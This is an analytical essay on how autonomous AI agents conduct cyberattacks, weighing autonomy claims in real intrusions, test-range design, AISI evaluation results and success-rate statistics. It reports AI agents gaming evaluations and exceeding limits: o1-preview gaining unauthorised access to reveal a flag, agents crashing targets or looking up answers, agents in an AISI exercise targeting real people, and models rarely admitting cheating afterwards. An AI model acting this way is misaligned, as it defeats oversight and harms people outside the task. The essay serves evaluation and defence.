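Investigators of real attacks did not set them up, so they have to work out how independent the agents were. On 2 November 2026, a week before Life.ru's item, Positive Technologies announced its findings on the three-hour intrusion into a Russian company. It said AI agents had presumably carried out the entire attack. Kommersant noted that Positive Technologies has not named the victim.

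In its headline for the announcement, CNews omitted the word "presumably" and stated as fact that AI agents carried out the whole attack. Denis Goydenko, head of incident response at Positive Technologies, said more cautiously that the signs gave his team grounds to suppose that agents could have gone through the entire attack chain on their own.

The signs came from what the attackers left behind on the company's machines. Dozens of small programs appeared and ran on several servers within seconds of one another. The attackers tried different ways of moving through the network in parallel. They did difficult technical work but also made elementary mistakes, such as commands with the wrong syntax, and they quickly followed each failure with a correction or a new approach. Some of their steps seemed illogical from a human point of view. They also made little effort to hide.

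Most of these signs, considered individually, have ordinary explanations. A conventional program can start others on many servers within seconds, several people can try several routes at once, and people in a hurry mistype commands. Whether a step looks illogical depends on which humans the investigator compares it with. The rapid corrections are better evidence, because a fixed program can't rewrite itself after an unexpected failure. Something had to read each error and respond, and a language model can do that repeatedly and almost immediately much more easily than a person can.

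Together the signs make it likely that a model wrote and repaired most of the attackers' programs. They are much weaker evidence of who made the six decisions. A person almost certainly chose the victim, or at least the kind of victim. The same person could have watched the agents throughout and told them every half hour which machine looked most promising, and the traces on the servers might have been the same. The claim that the attack was "fully carried out by AI agents" could therefore be false even if agents typed every command.

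*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an extortion attack in which agents did in less than ten hours what would normally take several teams of human testers about two weeks. The opening sentence describes a human attacker who used AI to breach the network "autonomously". But according to a diagram caption further down, the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while specialised agents carried them out, shared results and adapted.

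The agents seem to have started after the attacker already had a way into the network. They then mapped it, searched for passwords and responded to what they found. They also wrote an 80-page report on the victim's security because the attacker told them to. The attacker set the goal and made the important choices, while the agents made many smaller ones very quickly. This meaningfully changes what one criminal can do in a day, but the attack was far from fully autonomous.

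Some of Unit 42's evidence is better than what Positive Technologies had. The investigators found signs of parallel calls to several AI models, and files in which agents had passed notes to one another. But they also relied on the attacker, who told them during the ransom negotiations that he had used advanced AI models and special software for attacking with agents. He had good reason to sound as powerful as possible, because he was demanding money.

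### How much of the work is 11%?

Investigators sometimes express autonomy as a percentage. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI Research, analyses a Russian-speaking criminal who worked alone and used Google's Gemini model through a program for coding agents. Over a month, the agent helped him run a small network of hijacked computers, including eight at a dental clinic. According to the article's summary, he moved the whole operation to a new server in six minutes "while doing just 11% of the work himself".

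The body of the article shows that the 11% is the criminal's share of the text in the logs, and that the AI wrote the other 89%. Share of text is a poor measure of work, because he typed short requests in Russian and the agent answered with long programs and explanations. His share would have been small no matter how closely he directed the agent.

TrendAI Research also estimated that the agent did 80% of the design, all of the programming and running of commands, and 90% of the diagnosis of faults. These estimates are more informative because they count some of the decisions separately, although the article does not explain how the researchers arrived at them. The researchers compared the criminal to a product manager and the AI to his engineering team. He set the goals, but the agent sometimes went beyond them, making 59 suggestions he had not asked for.

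The criminal gave the instruction at 12:42, and the new server was running six minutes later. But when he came back from a break at 14:20, none of the hijacked computers had connected to it. The agent eventually worked out that the old server was interfering and told him to shut it down, which he did. At 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after the original instruction, the agent confirmed that all the computers were back.

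The agent also worked out less for itself during the move than the single instruction that started it might suggest. That instruction told the agent to study a guide to the migration, and the criminal had earlier had the AI write up how the old system worked, so much of what the agent needed to know was already written down.

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the operation. That figure alone doesn't show how much control the hackers kept. Their share could have included choosing the victims and approving the most important steps, which would have left them firmly in charge, or it could have been only restarting agents that had crashed.

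### Why logs are better evidence than traces

An agent's log contains its instructions, the model's replies, the actions it took and the results. An investigator with the complete log can see whether a person sent the agent any messages after it started and what the agent did next. The agent's actions also leave traces on the target. These show that a program ran on a server at a certain time, but not the conversation that led to it, which took place on the attacker's computer or at an AI company.

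Unit 42 investigated another case in 2026 that shows the value of logs. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected an agent to the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent accidentally exposed the hacker's whole working directory to the internet, and Unit 42 found the agent's session logs there. In a session from May, the investigators recovered no human input beyond the initial task. The agent looked for targets, found attack tools on the internet, abandoned one type of target as not worth the effort and chose another. It decided to examine only a sample of the many systems it had found.

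This agent made nearly all the decisions that people made in the other cases, including when to give up on something, but it failed to break into anything. The confirmed breaches in the same investigation, which included data stolen from three organisations, came from attacks that the hacker carried out by hand. The case is therefore good evidence that the agent worked independently, but poor evidence of its ability. The three-hour intrusion clearly succeeded, but how much people directed it is uncertain.

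Even logs can be incomplete. The recovered session breaks off before the events end, and the hacker controlled the agent through a messaging app, where he could have sent instructions that Unit 42 never saw. A log of one run also leaves out any work people did beforehand, such as writing special instructions, which this hacker had done. Still, an incomplete log shows some of what the agent was told, while an investigator with only traces has to guess at all of it.

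Better methods may get more information from traces. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that knowledge of attacking agents' signatures and behaviour was "almost entirely lacking". Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on part of this problem in *Say Shibboleth*. They built decoy services that an attacking agent can use only if it first writes something, such as a record explaining a change. Models have recognisable habits of wording, so the text helps to identify the model behind the attack.

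Their method picked the right model out of 15 with an average accuracy of about 90%. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, it picked the right harness 92% of the time. The agents' writing still helped identify them when the researchers told them to hide their identity. This could help defenders a great deal, but it identifies the software that acted, not any person who may have been directing it. A model's style stays much the same whether it chose the next target itself or an operator named one.

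Timing might help a little, but if an attack pauses for ten minutes and then changes direction, it could mean that an operator stepped in or that the model was waiting for a slow search to finish. In the October exercise on the Standoff range, the organisers could check the defenders' guesses about who was behind each attack because they had arranged the attacks themselves. Investigators of real intrusions can't check their guesses this way, so they can't easily learn how often they are wrong.

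A company that runs an AI model can see much more of an attack made with it than the victims can. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign only because the hackers were using its platform, as CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out. If they had run an openly available model on their own computers, the only evidence might have been the traces they left on the victims' systems. This affects any count of autonomous attacks, including the five autonomous or nearly autonomous cases that Positive Technologies and ITMO University found among 55 documented uses of AI in attacks.

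The organisers of the four-hour test are in a far better position than these investigators because they ran the experiment, so they should have the logs, or at least have had the chance to keep them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that anyone who claims autonomy should publish complete logs that others can reproduce, but it would help if the organisers published only the first instruction they gave the agents and every later message from a person, with anything dangerous removed. If there were no later messages, and the first instruction did not point to a route, "independently" would be a fair description of how the agents chose their steps and corrected their mistakes.

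## What a path the organisers had not foreseen could mean

According to Life.ru, the agents took a path that the organisers *ne predusmatrivali*. The Russian verb can mean that they had not foreseen the path or that they had not planned for it. The organisers may have been surprised, or they may have prepared one route to the domain and given little thought to others.

### Four readings

Suppose the imaginary manufacturer builds a copy of its network for a test. The designers plan a route from the accountant's laptop, through a file server, to an administrator's account, but the agents reach that account by a different one.

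The least surprising possibility is that the agents took known steps in a new order. They might have used the weaknesses the designers planted but skipped the file server, or visited it last. A specialist reading the log would recognise every step.

The agents might also use a known weakness that the designers did not mean to include. The test network could contain an old program with a flaw that its maker announced years ago, because the real network it copies has the same program.

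Or the agents might find a weakness the designers did not know about. It could be a mistake in building the copy, such as an overly broad permission. It could also be a flaw in widely used software that the software's maker had missed. Finding one would be a far bigger achievement, and the flaw would affect every company that runs the software.

Finally, the agents might go outside the limits of the test, for instance by attacking the computers that run the test network or by finding the organisers' notes. They could then gain administrator rights without overcoming the network's defences.

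Life.ru's two-sentence summary does not show which of these happened. It reports no breach of the test's limits. A breach would probably have been a bigger story than the takeover, but such a short summary could have left one out. The item also mentions that AI can already look for "workarounds" during an attack, which fits all four readings.

### Why test networks contain unplanned routes

Designers of a cyber range usually begin with the route they want attackers to take. *RangeFactory* (2026) notes that existing tests on multi-machine networks rely on a few fixed scenarios designed by experts. The paper's own system has automatically built 1,148 ranges around 287 attack chains. It checks each range by carrying out the attack from start to finish, which confirms that the planned route works but not that it is the only one. To rule out every other route, the designers would have to examine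 every program, account and permission on the network, which real companies rarely manage to do.

A few accidental weaknesses can also create many unplanned routes. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the designers plant one weakness at each. If every stage also has one accidental weakness that works equally well, there are 32 possible routes (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), only one of them planned. An agent that chose at random at each stage would have a 31 in 32 chance of taking an unplanned route. Weaknesses in a real network don't combine this freely, but a large network can easily have more than two options at a stage.

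In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents found valid vulnerabilities that were missing from the tests' reference list, even though six experienced security specialists had helped to build the tests. The list covered 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. Some of the unlisted vulnerabilities were already public, but others were new, including a flaw that GPT-5.5 found in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating content with AI. The paper also warns that its automatic checks may miss valid alternative routes. It did not test attacks on Windows domains, where chance can also affect the outcome. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested agents on a practice domain chosen partly because outcomes there depend on timing and luck.

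Organisers know the route in advance when they script the attack, as in the older exercises on Standoff Defend, but an agent's route can change from one run to the next. In one *AgentCyberRange* test, GPT-5.5 attacked the same service in two separate runs. In one run it tried a ready-made attack tool and failed, and in the other it wrote its own program and got in. Organisers who planned a single route should therefore expect agents to take others.

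### Unintended solutions

People who run hacking competitions have long called this an "unintended solution". The designer of a challenge has a method in mind, but a submitted flag shows only that the competitor obtained it, not how.

Unintended solutions can take a lot of skill or very little. *umassctf 2025* (2025), a blog post by a member of the winning team at that year's UMass CTF competition, describes a cryptography challenge that nobody solved during the event. The blogger solved it a few hours after the end, using a method the challenge's author had not intended. When GitHub (2022) designed a challenge for the Ekoparty conference, by contrast, its staff realised that players could easily get around the first version, so they redesigned it. If they had missed the shortcut, the first player to take it would have surprised them without doing anything clever.

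Organisers sometimes reject such solutions. In *Grayhat -> Secarmy CTF*, a participant complains that a competition meant for exploring every path declared one of them invalid. Other organisers fix the challenge and release it again. The platform rCTF advises organisers who do this to encrypt the new version's source files so that players can't compare the two versions and see where the unintended path was.

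In a test of AI agents, the kind of unintended solution matters. If an agent gets through the network's defences by a route the organisers had not foreseen, its success is legitimate and counts. If it exploits a flaw in the scoring, it meets the condition for success without doing what that condition was supposed to measure. An agent can also leave the test altogether, as happened in July 2026, when agents in an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

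A scoring flaw probably does not explain the four-hour result, provided that the organisers checked the agents' rights and did not just accept their report. The goal was to gain administrator rights over the domain, so an agent was unlikely to pass that check without achieving the goal. An agent could still have obtained those rights by going outside the test's limits.

### AI systems that took unintended routes

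OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety report from September 2024, describes an early and well-documented case. OpenAI gave its models o1-preview and o1-mini more than a hundred hacking challenges. In one of them, the program o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model looked around the network and found that a mistake in the set-up gave it access to the software that managed the challenges. It tried to repair the broken challenge, failed, and started a new copy it had altered to reveal the flag.

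OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and not very different from ordinary troubleshooting. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because when the model's goal proved impossible, it acquired more access than it had been given. This is an example of "reward hacking", in which a model finds an easier way to score than the one its testers had in mind. OpenAI did not observe it on the same kind of task when it tested the later o1 model.

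The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since looked for such cases systematically, using an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that in one set of security tasks, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved by cheating. Agents had crashed the server they were attacking instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, and the scoring had counted this as a success. In another set, agents found answers on the internet in at least 0.3% of the logs.

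Hamin and Edelman count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, and so spoils the measurement. NIST, the US standards agency to which the centre belongs, explains that this depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule. This standard is sensible for a test of one particular skill, but it would be too strict for the four-hour test if the organisers only wanted to know whether agents could take the domain, since any route through the network would have shown that they could.

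AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a narrower definition: an agent cheats if it acts outside the task's scope or breaks a rule to take a shortcut. All five models analysed attempted this at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts at 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews its logs by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. Bulavin's organisers therefore couldn't have relied on the agents to tell them whether the path stayed within the rules.

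*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined how six recent models had recovered 1,056 flags in hacking challenges. The agents obtained 72.9% of the flags through a real attack and another 10.9% through reasoning that human reviewers confirmed. The remaining 16.2% had neither a real attack nor confirmed reasoning behind them. Of these, 151 were exposed, so an agent could read them without attacking anything, and 17 involved memory or an outside source.

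When agents solved a challenge without the skill it was supposed to test, the designers had usually left the answer where the agents could find it. Most of the challenges were much smaller than a company network, and a domain has no single secret string that a designer could expose. But a designer can leave an administrator's password where an agent will find it, which has much the same effect.

### From surprise to creativity

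To conclude that the system was creative because the path was unforeseen, one has to assume that the organisers really had not foreseen it, that a path experts miss is hard to find, and that the agents worked it out instead of remembering it or stumbling on it. One also has to assume that working out such a path amounts to creativity.

Bulavin is probably right that the organisers had not planned for the path. If they were his colleagues, he could have asked them. But they may have missed it because they never looked, and nobody has published how thoroughly the designers searched the network for other routes.

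The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that experts miss only difficult paths. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, o1-preview and o1-mini each solved fewer than 8% of the professional-level challenges, even with 12 attempts at each, and most of the solutions they found were shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. One model used a simple technique to solve a challenge meant to require an advanced one, and the challenge's designers had apparently never considered it. These models failed nearly all the time but still surprised experts, because the experts had overlooked easy routes. Current models are far stronger and may surprise experts by finding difficult paths, but we can't tell from the surprise alone whether a path was difficult or easy.

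The agents may also have known the path already. Language models learn from text that includes public accounts of attacks on domains, so a route that was new to the organisers could have been routine elsewhere. Milner and colleagues found few remembered or looked-up flags, which suggests that models seldom recall the answer to a specific challenge, but this doesn't rule out familiar methods, which are useful even on networks that a model has never seen. They also cite CyBiasBench, a study of 630 attack sessions in which each of five agents kept to a few types of attack, whatever its instructions. Human professionals rely on familiar methods too, so using a known path would make the agents' work less original but no less skilled.

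Persistence can also look like inspiration. РБК-Украина's *ИИ самостоятельно сломал более 100 сайтов*, a report on the hacker whose agents broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies, says specialists were struck by the AI's "inventiveness". In its example, the agents found no weakness in a large company's public applications, so they moved on to a less visible connected system and got in by trial and error. Looking for a connected system was a good but fairly standard idea, and the rest of the break-in took persistence.

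When agents try many things, what they find depends partly on luck. In the *AgentCyberRange* web tests, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the listed vulnerabilities over three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. A team of agents can try hundreds of things in a single run, as Qi and colleagues' did. If most of the attempts by Bulavin's agents failed, the one that worked may look much cleverer in a summary than it would in the log.

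A full log would help to separate reasoning from luck if someone read it in order. Milner and colleagues tested a detector that looked only at the command that first produced the flag. It raised the alarm for 28.2% of the flags that came from real attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless. The same command can reflect careful analysis or luck, depending on what information the agent already had.

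If the agents did reason their way to the path, they were creative at least in the everyday sense of solving a problem in a way the organisers had not thought of. Discovering a flaw that was new to everyone, as GPT-5.5 did in ComfyUI, would be stronger evidence of creativity. The organisers could give the same network to a few specialists who did not know the planned route. If most of them took the agents' path, the designers had probably missed something obvious.

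### Why the path still matters to a defender

A company that loses its domain is no better off if the attacker was unoriginal. Its network also contains routes that nobody planned, and agents that try everything may find them without having a new idea. In the three-hour intrusion that Positive Technologies investigated, the attackers got in through a configuration mistake that Goydenko told CNews was rather difficult to find by hand.

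How much defenders can learn from the four-hour test still depends on which path the agents took. If the agents took known steps in a new order, companies whose alarms rely on a particular sequence have reason to check them. If they used an old, published flaw, the remedy is to install the update. If they used a mistake the designers made while building the test network, the result would matter only to companies that make the same mistake. If they went outside the test's limits, the takeover would be a warning mainly to people who run such agents, since it would reveal little about how well an ordinary company's domain would withstand an attack.

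## How much a single four-hour success shows

Life.ru mentions only one success, and the only figure it gives is four hours. How well the success measures the agents' ability, and how well the four hours measure their speed, depends on facts that nobody has published. Better documented tests from 2026 show how much those facts matter.

### Four ways to count the time

Suppose four agents start work on the imaginary manufacturer's network at 9 a.m. and control its domain by 1 p.m. The clock time is four hours, but the agents' total working time could be as much as 16 hours. They could have used ten million tokens or several hundred million. The same job might have taken a human expert an afternoon or two weeks.

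Life.ru's figure of four hours is almost certainly clock time, but it is vague without a defined start and finish. The clock could have started when the organisers launched the agents or when the agents got into their first machine, and stopped when an agent obtained administrator rights or when a person confirmed them. The organisers might also have left out time lost to a crash. Such choices can change the figure a lot. The criminal whose AI agent moved his operation to a new server in "six minutes" had to wait another two and a half hours for all the hijacked computers to connect to it.

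The elapsed time also depends on how fast the model's servers respond and how long each scan of the network takes, so the same agents doing the same work could finish in three hours one day and five another.

The clearest figures on computation come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by AISI. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, or roughly 4.7 million an hour. At that pace, one agent would use about 19 million tokens in four hours, and ten working at once would use about 190 million.

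AISI's own testing shows how much clock time and working time can differ. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the tests took place from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of that length would not fit back to back into four days, so AISI must have done some of them at the same time.

More computation improves results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, without requiring any technical skill from the operator. In separate AISI tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A team that took a domain with 20 million tokens would therefore be more impressive than one that needed 500 million, even if both finished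 in four hours.

Reports on AI progress often give a "time horizon" in hours, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. It can be confused with the time the model itself takes. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or in two days. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months for security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. By May, the best models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, so the measure was close to its limit. Bulavin's four hours, as Life.ru reports them, are not a time horizon, and nobody has published an estimate of how long an expert would have needed on the same network.

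Estimates of how long an expert would take are rough. For its range The Last Ones, AISI gave 14 hours in its original paper and 20 hours in a later post. That difference can change whether the AI looks more expensive than an expert. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated in April that each AI success on that range cost about $2,900 to $3,500, including the failed runs, while an expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours. At the same rates, 20 hours would cost $2,500 to $3,750, about the same as the AI. Newer models have since made the calculation out of date, as the $168 median on a harder network shows.

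### What makes a test network hard

AISI used to test models mainly on puzzles from hacking competitions. It moved to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Its ranges have several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Changing any of these can make the same goal much easier or harder to reach.

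Agents on a large network have more machines to search and more information to track, but they also have more chances to find a careless mistake. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gives attackers fewer ways in but also less to navigate. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that Zero Energy may still be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

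Planted weaknesses make a test easier because they guarantee that at least one route exists, as in The Last Ones. AISI did not plant a route in Zero Energy, and security experts reviewed its design, so the models had to find a way in that the builders didn't know about.

Starting access can greatly affect the result even when the organisers think they have controlled it. AISI meant the models in Zero Energy to start outside the protected part of the network, with no account in any domain. A configuration mistake let them reach internal services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the models began as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had to take the domain, but they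 skipped part of the attack. AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

The four-hour test could contain a similar mistake. AISI made this one despite having expert help with the design of its test, and published the error in a technical report. A smaller team might not notice such a mistake, and its agents would then look more capable than they were.

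Active defenders can cut off an attacker's access, reset passwords or isolate a machine during an attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security operations centre and nobody, human or AI, responding to alarms. Agents on such a network can keep trying for hours, even when their failed attempts set off alarms.

Penalties for being noticed matter even without live defenders, because the organisers can end a run or deduct points when an alarm goes off. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reported an average success rate of 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks on networks but only 52% in tests of avoiding detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, so the newer model was hardly any better at staying hidden. If the organisers didn't penalise Bulavin's agents for setting off alarms, the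 agents might have done much worse under stricter rules.

### One success in one attempt

If the organisers ran the system once and it succeeded, its success rate over many repeats of the test on the same network could still be almost anything. The standard "exact" method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%.

The lower limit is 2.5% because the method rules out any success rate that would give a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. With only one attempt, the chance of a success is the same as the success rate. A system at the lower limit would succeed on its first try one time in 40. The upper limit is 100% because a system that always succeeds would also have produced this result.

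More runs narrow the interval, though slowly. Three successes in ten attempts give an interval of about 7% to 65%. When all *n* attempts succeed, the lower limit is the value of *p* at which *pⁿ* equals 0.025. Twelve successes in 12 attempts therefore give an interval of about 74% to 100%. That is much stronger evidence than one success in one attempt, although both have an observed success rate of 100%.

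These calculations assume that the organisers report every run. If they made 20 attempts and Bulavin mentioned the only one that worked, the interval would be about 0.1% to 25%. The omission wouldn't require dishonesty, because a product director asked about AI attacks would naturally describe the interesting run, and a news editor would leave out the other 19.

The four-hour time may have been selected in the same way. Several headlines gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. If four hours was the fastest of several runs, Bulavin's system might usually take 12 hours, or most of its runs might never have finished.

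### When an attacker doesn't need reliability

An attacker may need only one success. If each run independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). An attacker who can pay for ten runs can do them in parallel, which takes no longer than one run. At Zero Energy's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, ten runs would cost $1,680, which is not much for a criminal who hopes to extort a large company.

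Even the low end of the interval isn't very reassuring, because a system that succeeds 2.5% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 independent runs. One success is weak evidence of how dependable the agents are, but it does prove that they can succeed, and a patient attacker can keep trying.

This assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. If a system always succeeds against one network in five and always fails against the rest, its average success rate is 20%. Ten runs against one randomly chosen company would still have only a 20% chance of success, because they would all succeed or all fail. An attacker would do better to try ten companies once each, which brings the chance of at least one success back to about 89%. The hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites worked in roughly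 this way.

On a real network, a failed attempt can also alert the defenders. A company that notices the first attempt may close the route before the second, whereas the organisers of a test can reset the test network after each run. If each run had a 30% chance of alerting the defenders, ten runs would alert them at least once about 97% of the time. Repetition therefore helps most against companies that don't monitor their networks, or when the attacker doesn't care which company they get into.

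### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The Last Ones is AISI's best-known range. It simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, where the attacker must steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens per run.

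In early tests with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. With larger budgets, Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps, but Bowley notes that its runs ranged from 11 to 22. Its best run completed twice as many steps as its worst, so a single run can give a misleading impression of what the model can do.

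The best run also shows why counting steps can mislead. It covered 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that an expert would need about six hours for those steps and about eight for the last ten. Domain control usually comes before the end of an attack, so the time an agent takes to reach it may be a poor guide to how long the rest would take. In July, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach the seventh step, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh, and then stalled.

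In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. These scores are out of date, since AISI had newer results for both models by May.

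AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. The test network has three separate groups of domains, for the company's offices, its management systems and its research. The goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. The network has no planned route, so there is no fixed number of steps to complete. The models were given this goal and worked without human help or internet access.

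| Range | Reported | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 (superseded) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Spring 2026 (superseded) | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
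| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for Mythos Preview in April and May overlap so much that luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and the two newer models succeeded in every run they finished, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

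AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. But several conditions helped the models. Besides the mistake in the starting access, AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do for a hacker. The results are very strong evidence that the models can find their way through a carefully built network on their own, but they don't show that the models could do it while a capable security team was trying to stop them.

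Zero Energy is also the closest documented match for the four-hour test, because both ended with control of a domain. Models available to testers in November 2026 could take a well-protected domain in every run, so Bulavin's claim that a team of agents took one once is easy to believe. Four hours is shorter than the fastest run on Zero Energy, but this doesn't show that Bulavin's agents were better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because his network may have been far easier.

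### What would make the four-hour test comparable

The most useful missing information is the number of runs, with the outcome and duration of each. The organisers could publish this in one sentence without helping attackers. Together with a definition of when timing started and stopped, it would show whether four hours was typical or lucky.

The organisers would also need to describe the network, its defenders and the agents' starting access, and disclose any attack route they had planted. An expert's estimate of how long the work would take a human would help readers compare the test with The Last Ones. Running a publicly available model on the same network would be a better check, because its results would show directly how hard the network was.

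Readers would need to know the model, the number of tokens and the tools to compare the agents themselves. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* shows why the tools matter. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. When the firm gave attack software to the model ranked 15th, that model matched the leader.

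Life.ru's summary mentions resources, stealth and the consequences for other systems as factors to consider. The consequences for other systems matter because agents that crash half the servers while taking over the domain may pass a test, but would quickly attract attention in a working company.

One success in 12 runs, with a planted route and an account to start from, would add little to what AISI had already reported in April. Ten successes in 12 runs on a large network would be more impressive than Zero Energy if the agents started from outside, had no planted route, and the security team never noticed them.

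## Whether the result shows AI matching professional hackers

Life.ru's summary includes a warning, probably Bulavin's own, that the result does not yet prove that AI is better than professional hackers. A comparison would also have to cover the resources the attackers used, how well they stayed hidden and what happened to other systems.

Showing that AI matches or surpasses professional hackers requires having people and agents attack the same network under the same conditions. Nobody has published a human result for Bulavin's test network. In two of the most detailed comparisons done elsewhere, the best AI entrants beat most of the people but lost to the very best of them.

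### How to score an attack

Whether an attacker reached the goal is the easiest part to score, because the attacker either gains administrator rights over the fictional manufacturer's domain or doesn't. Repeated runs show how often attackers succeed.

Resources are money and working time. For people these are mostly wages, and for agents they are the price of the computation plus the wages of anyone who prepared their tools or watched them work. The most useful figure is the total cost per success, including failed runs.

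To measure stealth, the organisers need defenders who don't know when the attack will start. They can then record how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed, or how often they reached the goal undetected. Defenders learn from each attack, so the human hackers and the AI agents should face different teams of similar skill.

Effects on other systems include crashed servers, locked accounts and altered data. The organisers could count the affected machines and accounts and the hours it took to restore them.

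An attack can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose four agents take control of the manufacturer's domain in four hours for $300, but set off 40 alarms and lock 60 employees out of their accounts, while two human testers need three days and $4,000, but set off one alarm and disturb nobody. A criminal who wants to encrypt everything by the evening might prefer the agents, while a company that has ordered a test of its live network would prefer the human testers. Which attack is better overall depends on how much weight one gives to alarms and locked accounts.

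### Ten professionals on a university network

The best comparison with professionals took place on a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested several AI systems against ten professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission. All of them looked for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts, and each started with an ordinary student's access rights.

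The professionals received $2,000 each for about ten hours of work. The researchers ran their own multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but scored only the first ten. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent creates other agents as needed, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

The score for each vulnerability combined its severity with how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows the top four entrants, the second version of ARTEMIS and the lowest-scoring professional.

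| Entrant | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
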